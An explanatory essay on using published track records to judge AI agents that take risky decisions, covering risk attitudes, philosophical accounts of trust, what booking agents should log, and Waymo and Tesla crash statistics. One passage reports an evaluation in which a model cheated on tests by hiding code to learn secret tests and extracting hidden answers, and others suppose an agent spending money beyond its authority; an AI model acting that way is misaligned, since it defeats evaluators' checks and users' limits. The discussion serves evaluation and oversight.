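# Track records as a basis for trusting AI agents that make risky decisions

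## Why an agent's past results might justify trusting it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal with little supervision. A chatbot can tell a traveller which flights leave on Friday, whereas an agent can also compare the fares, buy the ticket, order a car to the airport and rebook if the traveller misses a connection. Most of these steps are decisions under uncertainty, because the agent has to choose before anyone knows whether the plane will be late or the fare will drop. A track record is a collection of an agent's past decisions and their outcomes, which people can use to compute rates (how often travellers missed a flight) and distributions (how much they paid). Some researchers want developers to compile and publish such records, as investment funds publish their returns, so that people can decide which agents to trust and with what.

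*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) makes the version of this proposal most relevant here. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, produced the report with a grant from OpenAI. One of its examples shows why a user might want to see an agent's record. The agent has to choose between two itineraries. With a long layover, the journey takes 14 hours with probability 0.4 and 16 hours with probability 0.6. With a short layover, it takes 8 hours with probability 0.4 and 20 hours with probability 0.6, since the traveller may miss the connection. Both itineraries take 15.2 hours on average.

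Suppose the agent books the short layover and the traveller gets home after 20 hours. She can learn very little from this about whether the agent chose well, because 20 hours was the more likely outcome of a bet that was on average no worse than the alternative. An eight-hour journey would not have shown that the agent chose well, either. To tell a poor choice from an unlucky one, she would have to know how the agent's bets of this kind usually turn out, and few people travel enough to learn that from their own trips.

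### Risk attitudes

Two sensible people who agree on the odds can still disagree about whether a bet is worth taking. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both value an evening at restaurant A, a fashionable new place that takes no reservations, more than twice as highly as an evening at restaurant B, a mediocre one that does. Both think they have a 50% chance of a table at A and are certain of one at B. Nate tries A, while Kate books B. Since they have the same values and beliefs, they must differ in their risk attitudes, meaning how much weight each gives to bad outcomes compared with good ones when results are uncertain. An assistant given only their restaurant rankings and the odds could not choose well for both of them.

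The standard theory of rational choice leaves no room for this difference. It ranks an action A by its expected utility,

EU(A) = Σ u(A|Sᵢ) · p(Sᵢ),

which means taking each possible state of the world Sᵢ, multiplying the value of the result in that state by the probability of the state, and adding up the products. If an evening without a table counts as zero, half a chance of something worth more than twice as much as B beats B, and Kate has made a mistake. Yet the formula also treats some very different gambles as equals. A coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 has an expected utility of 4.5. So does a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. A lottery with a million balls, one of which wins 5.5 million while every other loses 1, comes out at almost exactly 4.5 as well. Nearly everybody would distinguish among the three. A risk-neutral agent does not, a risk-averse agent gives up some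 expected value to avoid the worst results, and a risk-prone agent does the opposite. (Some theorists prefer to build the dislike of risk into the utilities themselves; for the design of a booking agent little turns on this.)

Few of the people who would use such agents are risk-neutral. In experiments by the economists Holt and Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral. A developer who offered everybody the same risk-neutral agent would therefore be taking bets that most customers would decline.

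Good results can be as misleading as bad ones. Suppose a cautious saver learns that her financial adviser staked her whole pension on a wild bet, which paid off and left her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If her risk attitude is only a strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing she valued, but she has lost something if she cares in its own right about not having her savings gambled with. A list of results would tell her everything she cares about in the first case, but in the second she also needs to know what risks the adviser took, including those that never led to a loss.

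### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Relying on an agent means acting on its decisions. Trusting it involves more, though philosophers disagree about how much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes the common view that trust is reliance plus an extra factor, usually tested by how people may fittingly react when things go wrong. A person can be disappointed when her alarm clock breaks, but she can feel betrayed when a friend forgets a promise to wake her. Clatterbuck and colleagues use the story that Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. If a neighbour did so without Kant's knowledge, then missed a meeting because Kant stayed at home, the neighbour would have no complaint against him. A customer whose scheduling app fails without warning does seem to have a complaint, if not against the app then against the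 company behind it.

Research on automation often defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because of expectations about that party. This definition, which comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman and is cited in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026), does not mention betrayal. Lee and See, in the same line of research, set the goal of appropriate reliance, in which people rely on a system neither more nor less than its performance warrants. In both cases, trust is a fact about the user, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) points out that people can trust systems that do not deserve it and avoid good systems whose workings they cannot see.

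Agents are harder for users to judge than chatbots. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) observes that most research on trust in AI concerns systems that recommend or inform. Users can inspect the output of those systems before anything happens. When an agent sends an email or alters a file, the user must also judge whether it should have acted at all. An AI travel agent might find an excellent fare and buy it with money the user never meant to spend, which would demonstrate its skill but leave doubt about whether it respects the limits of its authority.

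The account of trustworthiness on which Clatterbuck and colleagues build comes from the philosopher Karen Jones. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness* she defines it as a relation among two parties and a domain: B is trustworthy for A in domain D if B is competent in D and would take the fact that A is counting on her as a compelling reason to do what A is counting on. "Compelling" here does not mean overriding. A trustworthy friend may fail to turn up because her child is in hospital, but she needs an excuse of about that weight. Clatterbuck and colleagues turn the account into three conditions:

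- Competence: the agent is good at the tasks for which someone relies on it.
- Motivation: the agent treats that person's reliance as a compelling reason to act as expected.
- Evidence: the agent willingly and reliably signals both its competence and its motivation.

Jones treats the evidence condition as an addition to the other two. An agent that meets those two has what she calls basic trustworthiness, and reliable signals make it "rich". The distinction is useful for thinking about track records because publishing a record does not improve the agent. A user who picks a superb booking agent with no record has made a lucky guess. Jones says that trustworthiness nobody can recognise is of no use to people who need someone to count on. The signals must also be accurate, so a richly trustworthy person has to know the limits of her competence and neither oversell nor hide it. Certification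 boards and watchdogs can help her do this.

Language models weaken the signals people normally use to judge an adviser. An agent can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not it is good at the task, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that users may rely on errors because a system states them confidently. A human adviser's hesitation gives some indication of how sure she is, but an agent's fluent paragraph about the merits of a short layover may give none. This is a large part of the case for looking at what happened on past trips.

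On this account, an agent is competent at a particular task and, when decisions are risky, for a particular person. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two travellers, Pat and Matt, who hate waiting in airports equally and hate missing flights equally. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt one hour. An agent that leaves little time to spare might serve Matt well and be useless to Pat, even with the same share of missed flights. A developer also cannot assume that Matt has the same attitude to risk in every area of life. The report discusses a study by Dohmen and colleagues in which people's willingness to take risks in one area correlated with their willingness in another at about 0.5. That correlation is substantial, but it leaves many people who take risks with flights and avoid them with their pensions. A record of travel bookings is therefore poor evidence about how the same agent would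 manage someone's investments.

### The proposal: a menu of travel agents

Clatterbuck and colleagues regard openness about track records as the obvious way to meet the evidence condition. They ask the reader to imagine a developer who offers several AI travel assistants that buy flights and book cars. One is very risk-averse, another less so, and a third is risk-neutral. Each has a risk profile, that is, a preset risk attitude that the developer builds in and the user selects. Before release the developer tests the assistants, in simulated scenarios or with trial users, and collects for each one figures such as:

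- the percentage of flights missed;
- the average time that travellers spent in airports;
- the distribution of expenses, for instance the share of users who paid more than the listed price for a ticket.

The figures for missed flights and waiting times belong together because more cautious advice means longer waits. An agent that sends everyone to the airport six hours early will hardly ever cause a missed flight, so a table of missed flights alone would make it look like the best of the three. If the table also shows waiting times, the user can see how much longer she would wait for that safety and decide whether it is worth it to her. The report models this presentation on the information that American law requires pension plans to give savers about their investment options.

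To match a user with an assistant, the report suggests asking her one question: how willing are you to take risks, from 0 to 10? Her answer places her in one of five classes, each with a concrete behaviour set by experts or data. For an international flight, the agent gets her to the airport six hours ahead if she answers 0 or 1, four hours for 2 or 3, three for 4 to 6, two for 7 or 8, and one for 9 or 10. The question is deliberately crude, because general self-reports are more reliable than finer measures. Clatterbuck and colleagues review attempts to measure risk attitudes precisely by having people choose among hypothetical lotteries. They find that the results shift with the size of the stakes, the wording and the method, so much that different methods rank the same people differently.

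Clatterbuck and colleagues also argue that developers have a moral duty to test an agent extensively before release, because it acts with some independence and they cannot foresee everything it will do. They compare the developer to a motorist, who is negligent if she has never had her brakes checked and reckless if she knows they are bad and drives anyway. Testing guards against negligence, but it exposes the developer to the charge of recklessness, since once the failure rates are known, somebody must decide which of them are acceptable. Letting users choose from a menu with the records in front of them shifts part of that decision to the users, but not all of it. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that a developer could responsibly offer a financial assistant that puts all its clients' money into lottery tickets, however frank its published record.

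### Off-the-shelf tools and proxies

The menu suits off-the-shelf tools much better than proxies. Clatterbuck and colleagues call the travel assistants off-the-shelf tools. The developer of such a tool fixes its risk attitude, or at least keeps it within tight limits, and users control the result by choosing among products. A proxy represents one particular user and tries to take the risks that she would take. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in her name is the natural example, because other people will read its conduct as hers. If it gambles where she would have played safe, it represents her badly even when the gamble succeeds.

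Users can predict how a tool will behave by looking up how it has performed for other people, but to predict a proxy they must rely on knowing themselves and on how closely the developer has fitted the agent to them. Records for proxies are scarce because each proxy is fitted to a different user's risk attitude. Ten thousand people who each take five trips with the same preset assistant produce 50,000 trips of evidence about it, whereas if each person had a proxy, there would be only five trips of evidence about each agent. A developer could still pool some of these records. If the proxies share the software that fills in passenger names, for example, the developer can count misspelt tickets across all of them, since that error has nothing to do with anybody's risk attitude. But the developer cannot tell from the pooled figures how the bets taken for Kate will turn out when most of the trips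 in the pool reflect bets taken for people like Nate.

There is a range of mixed designs between the two, such as a default attitude that adjusts partway towards the user's. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards starting from preset classes and then letting each agent learn from its user within a single domain, for example by asking after a few trips whether the layovers were too long. This would probably make the agent more agreeable to work with, but it conflicts with their plan for track records, a problem they do not discuss. Each adjustment moves the agent further from the configuration that produced the published figures, so a user who chose the cautious assistant for its record may, after a year, be using one with almost no record. Even for agents that have not been adjusted, Clatterbuck and colleagues expect little evidence to be available when agents first come into use.

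### Prediction and motivation

An agent's past results can at best support a forecast. If it caused few missed flights in the past, it will probably cause few in future. For some theorists, such a forecast is enough for trust. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as a level of subjective probability that another agent will perform some action. Under his definition, a long, accurate record would provide nearly everything someone needs to decide whether to trust an agent.

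Jones rejects accounts of this type, and her reasons form the main objection to basing trust on records. She argues that if trustworthiness means only a high probability of doing what one is trusted to do, any motive will suffice, whether fear, habit, vanity or goodwill. Such an account also leaves out the person who trusts, since it describes only a relation between an agent and an action. And the category explains nothing, because people who act well for such different reasons have nothing else in common. She illustrates the danger with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*, which Russell Hardin had used to defend the view that trustworthy people act from an interest in continuing a relationship. A merchant named Trifonov and an army officer use army funds for private profit, which suits them both. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that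 there was ever a deal. Until then, the officer would have found no warning in a record of their dealings.

A traveller may not need trust in this demanding sense. A forecast of the agent's behaviour may be enough for her to decide how far to rely on it, which fits the aim of appropriate reliance adopted in much of the research on automation. But the Trifonov case shows how such a forecast can fail. The merchant's good conduct depended on a circumstance that changed, and the officer needed to know his motives to see which circumstance to watch. If an agent books well because its developer currently earns nothing from steering travellers towards particular airlines, its conduct could likewise change when that circumstance does.

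Clatterbuck and colleagues reply to the objection by changing the object of trust. It is unclear whether an AI agent has motives, but the same is true of institutions, and people trust those. A customer who knows nothing about a bank clerk's character can still trust the bank with her money if its rules, routines and incentives make its clerks act as customers expect. Similarly, the user of a designed system trusts the partnership of the agent and the people who oversee it. The motivation condition then depends on whether somebody has built and maintained the system so that it responds to the fact that she is counting on it. For risky decisions, this includes having some mechanism by which her attitude to risk affects what the agent does.

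The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that an AI system often acts jointly with certain people, and that which people depends on who supervises it. In 2016 a self-driving Google car hit a bus after wrongly predicting that the bus would yield. Nyholm assumes that the passenger was neither expected nor able to supervise the car, while Google's engineers monitored its performance and updated it regularly. Google accepted some of the responsibility, and on Nyholm's view it was right to do so. A user who lets an agent book her travel unattended is in much the same position as that passenger, so she has to trust the developer as well as the agent.

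This seems a good answer to the charge that a machine has no motives. It gives less support to relying on track records, because most of the evidence about the partnership's motivation lies outside them. Clatterbuck and colleagues in effect concede this by listing other signals that developers should send. An agent could report a bad outcome when it happens, tell the user that the outcome had a 20% chance of happening, and ask whether she still wants decisions of that kind. The company could submit to outside audits and protect employees who criticise it. It could also state in advance what it will take responsibility for, as Google did when it promised to assume the legal risk if users of its Duet AI tool faced copyright claims. A track record can add evidence of motivation if it runs long enough to show what the developer did after learning of failures, but a table of missed flights does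 not contain that information.

The report does not address a further problem with its case to developers, much of which appeals to their interests: users will abandon agents they do not trust, and regulators will be harder on them. Jones uses the Trifonov story to show that self-interest cannot ground trustworthiness, because a self-interested party responds to other people's reliance only while it benefits from doing so. A developer that is careful only to protect its reputation would therefore meet Gambetta's standard but not Jones's. Audits and binding promises help because developers then face penalties if they stop being careful, but on Jones's view, a party that keeps its word only to avoid a penalty is reliable but not trustworthy.

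An accident that Clatterbuck and colleagues analyse for its lessons about responsibility shows that a run of good results can hide a missing safeguard. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian at night. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the route more than 70 times. American safety investigators named her distraction by a phone as the probable cause, but they also found that an automatic braking system would probably have prevented the crash. Uber had disabled the system, but Vasquez believed it was on. Someone reading an accurate log of the earlier trips might not have learned that it was off.

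## Recording decisions, outcomes and exposure

What a track record can show depends on what the developer stores about each decision. Fares change within hours, delay forecasts disappear, and a month later the agent may run on a different model, so nobody can fill in most of the missing details afterwards. For the risk-neutral assistant on the menu of three travel agents, an entry might look like this (the trip is invented):

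| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Get the traveller from Lisbon to Glasgow on Friday for at most €300 |
| Options and information | A: 50-minute connection in Amsterdam, €190, due at 18:00. B: three-hour connection, €190, due at 20:10. Three months of delay figures for the incoming flight |
| Probability | 8% chance of a missed connection with A, 1% with B |
| Action | Bought A without asking the traveller |
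| Outcome | Missed the connection and arrived at 09:00 on Saturday (known on Friday evening). The airline refunded the hotel (known 41 days later) |
| Severity | 15 hours late; €130 for a hotel, later refunded |
| Human intervention | A support worker rebooked the second flight by phone |
| Version | Risk-neutral profile, release 3.2, with permission to spend up to €300 unasked |

The entry needs to include the task because what counts as a failure depends on what the traveller asked for. A night in Amsterdam may not trouble someone who wanted the cheapest way home, but it would be a serious failure for someone with a wedding on Saturday morning.

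A record of the options and the information available at the time lets a reader judge the choice separately from the luck. Itinerary A had an 8% chance of arriving 15 hours late, which works out to an average delay of 72 minutes after 18:00. B's average was about 138 minutes, nearly all of it from the longer wait. A risk-neutral agent was therefore right to buy A, even though the traveller missed her flight, while a cautious agent should have bought B. If the developer had stored only outcomes, nobody could tell whether the agent that bought A was risk-neutral and chose well or was cautious and chose badly.

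The agent has to state its probability before the outcome is known, since a figure supplied afterwards will tend to fit the outcome. One missed connection is weak evidence against an 8% forecast. But if travellers miss 100 out of 500 connections to which the agent gave 8%, instead of the expected 40 or so, the agent is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match the observed frequencies. The developer then knows to correct the forecasts and can leave the rule for choosing between itineraries unchanged.

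The developer should record what the agent did from the logs of the tools it used, not from the agent's own summary. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply reliability engineering, the study of how machines fail, to AI agents. They argue that the definition of failure should cover unacceptable steps, such as unauthorised actions and privacy breaches, as well as wrong results. By that standard, an agent that spends money without permission has failed, even if it got a good fare. An agent that notices it lacks the information to decide and hands the decision to a person has behaved reliably.

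Recording severity distinguishes a 15-minute delay from a lost day. The safest way to record it is in raw hours and euros, so that people who disagree about how bad a lost day is can apply their own scales.

If the record has no field for human intervention, the agent gets credit for other people's work. If the support worker had spotted the tight connection on Thursday and changed the ticket, the trip would look flawless. The agent can also be blamed for what a person did. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a federal filing in which Tesla classed a crash of one of its cars as a remote-operator collision, which a bare count of crashes would attribute to the software. *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*, published by Understanding Robots, says that a car's performance with a safety driver does not necessarily predict its performance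 without one.

The version is one exact configuration of model, instructions, tools and permissions. Pan and colleagues say that when any of these changes, the developer must document the change and retest whatever it affects, because evidence from the previous configuration may no longer be valid. If entries don't record the version, the developer cannot tell which of them are still valid.

### Why failures need a denominator

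To calculate the rate of missed flights, the developer needs the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred. It therefore has to store the uneventful trips as well as the missed flights. Suppose travellers missed 45 flights in 9,000 trips with the cautious agent and 30 in 1,500 trips with the risk-neutral one. The cautious agent has more missed flights but a lower rate, 0.5% compared with 2%.

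Pan and colleagues show the same reversal in real data. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions on which a car leaves autonomous mode, together with the miles driven. For December 2017 to November 2019 the figures for four companies were:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
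| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate, because it drove about 2.7 million miles while Zoox drove fewer than 100,000. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports without exposure data only to classify the causes of failures, not to compute rates. California still collects both incident reports and mileage. Its Department of Motor Vehicles reports that companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

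Dividing failures by exposure does not correct a poor definition of failure. A disengagement rate, for example, does not measure crashes. Many disengagements depend on a test driver's judgement, so the rate misses dangerous driving in which nobody took over. If two companies used the same software, the one with nervous test drivers could also have a higher rate than the one with complacent drivers.

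### Late outcomes and disputed successes

Outcomes take time to arrive, and a developer who computes rates too early will get them wrong. Suppose travellers booked 1,000 trips with an agent last month. They have completed 900 and missed flights on 18 of those, so the rate so far is 2%. Dividing by 1,000 gives 1.8% because it counts the 100 trips still to come as successes. The developer should mark each entry as pending until its outcome is known, then record that date. Early figures can also overstate costs, as with the hotel bill in Amsterdam, which looked like a loss for 41 days.

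Developers never learn of some outcomes. A traveller who paid €80 too much but never compared fares will not complain, so a developer who counts silence as success will overrate the agent. No one observes how a rejected itinerary would have turned out either, although the developer can find out part of this by checking whether the other flights ran on time.

Even when everyone knows what happened, someone must decide whether it counts as success. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

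The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about a secret set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule scores such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR scored them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

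METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR reports changing no conclusions as a result.

The spread from 11.3 to over 270 hours came entirely from the scoring rule, since the model's runs were the same each time. The same scoring problem could arise if a booking agent claimed a student discount for a traveller who is not a student. The ticket is cheap, but it works only if no one at the gate asks for a student card. A developer who stores only "success, €90" has decided that the booking counts as a success without disclosing that decision. If the developer stores what the agent did separately from the verdict and publishes the scoring rule, others can rescore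 the record under a rule they prefer.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has the most developed public record of an autonomous system. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles without a human driver. Of these, 92.1 million were in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on ordinary streets but not on motorways, where it has driven too little for a comparison.

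| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The classes overlap, since a fatal crash also counts as an injury crash. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anybody involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, regardless of who was at fault. It also groups deaths with serious injuries, because if a new technology turned serious injuries into deaths, a table of serious injuries alone would show an improvement.

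Waymo puts a crash in the most severe class only if a police report codes someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal. If it cannot get the report before publication, it marks the crash as "unknown". There are so few of the most severe crashes that a couple of unknown cases could change the result. Waymo estimates that it had 55 fewer of these severe crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three where 58 would be expected. If two unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to about 91%.

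A comparison group is the set of people or systems whose results on similar tasks are compared with the agent's. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the counties where it operates. The human drivers' crash counts come from state police records, and their mileage comes from official traffic estimates. Crash rates vary within a city, so Waymo weights the human rates by where its own cars drive. If its cars cover a third of their miles downtown, the human crash rate downtown gets a third of the weight in the benchmark.

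The reduction in crashes that Waymo reports depends at least as much on the human benchmark as on the cars. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This is mainly why Waymo reports a reduction of 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles. ABC15's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* presents a different analysis, based on federal data, that put the injury crash rate of robotaxis in Phoenix 62% below that of human drivers, compared with 71% in Waymo's own figures. The analysis gave the robotaxis a lower crash rate than Waymo does (0.47 against 0.56) but found a smaller advantage because its human rate was only 1.24, against Waymo's 1.95.

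Both sides of a comparison must also count the same thing. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds one vehicle to Waymo's count. Across the United States in 2022, the police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the national number of crashes would make the company look almost twice as bad as it is. Waymo instead compares crashed vehicles with crashed vehicles. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them, because police records do not list vehicles that nobody hit.

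**Under-reporting.** Waymo's sensors register small bumps that a human driver might never report. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 60% of crashes that damage only property and 32% of those that injure someone are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the missing 32%. If it divides the police figure by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate was about 2.56 per million miles, and without the correction Waymo's advantage would be about 74% instead of 82%. The estimate is national and may not fit these five cities. Waymo does not correct the human rates for crashes with airbag deployment or serious injuries, so if any of those crashes went unreported, its true advantage is larger than the published one.

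Quartz, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports three criticisms of an earlier edition of these figures: Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, catastrophic crashes are too rare to yield more than a few cases, and much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies with its partners.

The comparison holds for mapped roads because the human drivers in it use the same areas, but it is not evidence about country roads or about snow, which is rare in these cities. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where 58 were expected. That is a large difference, but three crashes are too few to show which situations remain dangerous. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for one.

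Outsiders can check only part of Waymo's analysis of its own safety. Waymo publishes the identifier of every federal crash report it uses, so others can check how it classified the crashes, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute, whom Waymo (2026) quotes in its June update, finds that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions. But Waymo supplies the mileage data and chooses the benchmark. Still, the benchmark's injury crash rate for human drivers would have to be more than five times too high to explain the whole difference between them and Waymo, and none of the known problems with the benchmark comes close to that.

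The choice of comparison group is also debatable. A comparison with all local drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. A traveller who would otherwise take a taxi might prefer a comparison with taxi drivers, but Waymo has found no public data on their crashes and miles. A study of insurance claims, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, found that over 25 million miles Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the official estimates of human mileage are annual averages.

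Waymo also pools the miles driven by every software version it has released. It argues that dividing them by version would leave too few for each comparison, and it relies on separate safety reviews to approve new releases. This is reasonable, but it makes the 82% an average over several years of software. A passenger who rides after an update has to trust Waymo's release process to keep the new version at least as good.

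Finally, crash rates omit harm that involves no collision. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services, including cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Yarin and Anand, who both worked on passenger safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a ride can go badly wrong for the people it affects even if the car hits nothing.

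### Federal crash reports and Tesla's robotaxis

Waymo volunteers much of this information, but American law requires less. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, named companies must report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough, for instance because an airbag deployed, a car needed towing or someone went to hospital. NHTSA last amended the order with effect from 16 June 2025. Companies must now report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly, and they no longer have to report a minor crash unless the property damage passes a threshold. A fall in reported minor crashes after that date may therefore be due to the new threshold. In May 2026, the agency sought approval to continue the collection and expected about 9,600 reports a year from some 110 companies, according to PolicyRisk's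 *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026).

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. The agency therefore warns that its crash counts are not adjusted for exposure, and that a company with more crashes may have driven many more miles. Companies can also ask to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions its maker designed it for, and the narrative of what happened. These are similar to the fields in the booking record that let a reader tell a bad decision from bad luck. A company must file its first report even if the facts are incomplete, and update it if it learns more, but it has no duty to look for more information. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, criticised a new version of the order for doing little about under-reporting.

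Fortune (2026) found that Tesla has used these provisions to withhold its crash narratives as confidential business information. The company began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with human safety monitors in the cars, and had reported 14 crashes after about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that in July 2026 Tesla announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" safety incident. Tesla's head of AI software said that any reported incidents involved others hitting its stationary cars. This may well be true, but a company that decides for itself which incidents are notable can report zero whatever its record.

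In October Tesla published a record closer to Waymo's. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* reports 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, with no injuries and no airbag deployments. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. It breaks the miles down by city and gives the number driven at night, in rain and in rush hour. The result is encouraging, but Waymo's rate would imply only about two injury crashes over that distance, so Tesla's having none does not show that its cars are safer than Waymo's.

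Tesla's 3.1 million miles can't be combined with the federal crash reports to get a full crash rate, because the mileage excludes all driving with a safety monitor on board, and at least some of the reported crashes happened with one. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written partly with AI, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi reports in the federal data on automated driving, up from 22 in July. It also counts eight crashes of Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab, split evenly between two federal files. The four in the robotaxi service happened at 5 mph or less and injured nobody. The other four involved cars with test drivers. Two of them caused injuries, and one happened at 53 mph. Tesla redacted the narratives for all four of the test-driver crashes.

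### Exposure for software agents

A mile is the same unit of exposure for every car company, but a booking agent has no obvious equivalent. Pan and colleagues suggest hours of work on tasks, or tool calls, which are the requests an agent sends to other software. Both are easy to log, but the agent controls how many it uses. If it checks every fare twice, it may double its tool calls and so halve its failures per call, even though travellers miss just as many flights.

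A fair unit of exposure should be something the agent cannot choose, such as a traveller's request for a trip. Connections are a poor unit for missed flights because the agent decides how many to book. Suppose a cautious agent and a risk-neutral agent each handle 1,000 trips. The cautious agent books direct flights whenever it can, so only 100 of its trips have a connection, and its travellers miss three. The risk-neutral agent books 600 connections, and its travellers miss 12. If no other flights were missed, the cautious agent did worse per connection (3% against 2%) but much better per trip (0.3% against 1.2%). The rate per connection gives it no credit for avoiding connections. The total should also include requests that the agent declined or abandoned, labelled separately, or an agent could improve its record by turning down difficult journeys.

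Different types of failure need different units of exposure. Misspelt names should be counted per ticket issued, and unauthorised spending per task in which the agent had access to a payment card, whether or not it bought anything.

Requests also differ in difficulty, so Waymo's weighting is useful here too. Suppose people who book for themselves miss flights on 1% of domestic trips and 4% of intercontinental ones. If an agent's requests are half domestic and half intercontinental, the right human benchmark for it is 2.5%, regardless of the average for all travellers. The weights should come from what the traveller fixed, such as the route, the dates and the budget. If the developer also adjusted for the number of connections, it would excuse the agent for choosing itineraries with more of them.

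Finding those human figures would be harder than it was for Waymo. Police do not record missed flights, and travellers who book for themselves forget their small mishaps, while an agent's log preserves every one. An uncorrected comparison would therefore tend to make people look more reliable than they are, as it does with minor car crashes. For agents in general, Pan and colleagues report that no field repository yet links each failure to exposure, version and operating context. They think the existing registry of agent incidents can help people find similar cases but cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail.

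## Choosing the metrics

Once a developer has recorded an agent's decisions, outcomes and exposure, it has to choose which figures to compute from them. The most obvious choice, an average such as the mean cost of a trip, can rank agents in the opposite order from the one a careful traveller would choose.

Suppose a missed flight costs a traveller $400 and each hour of waiting at the airport costs her $20. A developer tests its three travel agents on many thousands of similar trips and gets the results below. (All the figures are invented, and the risk-neutral agent takes bigger chances here than in the earlier examples.)

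| Agent | Flights missed | Wait | Cost of waiting | Average cost of missed flights | Expected cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5% | 150 minutes | $50 | $2 | $52 |
| Moderate | 2% | 96 minutes | $32 | $8 | $40 |
| Risk-neutral | 4% | 60 minutes | $20 | $16 | $36 |

The risk-neutral agent is cheapest on average, and the cautious one costs almost half as much again. The ranking reverses if we count only the costliest 5% of trips, which is 50 out of 1,000 for each agent. With the cautious agent, five of those 50 travellers missed their flights and lost $450 each, including the wait, while the other 45 lost only the $50 of waiting, for an average of $90. With the moderate agent, 20 travellers lost $432 and 30 lost $32, for an average of $192. With the risk-neutral agent, 40 lost $420 and ten lost $20, for an average of $340.

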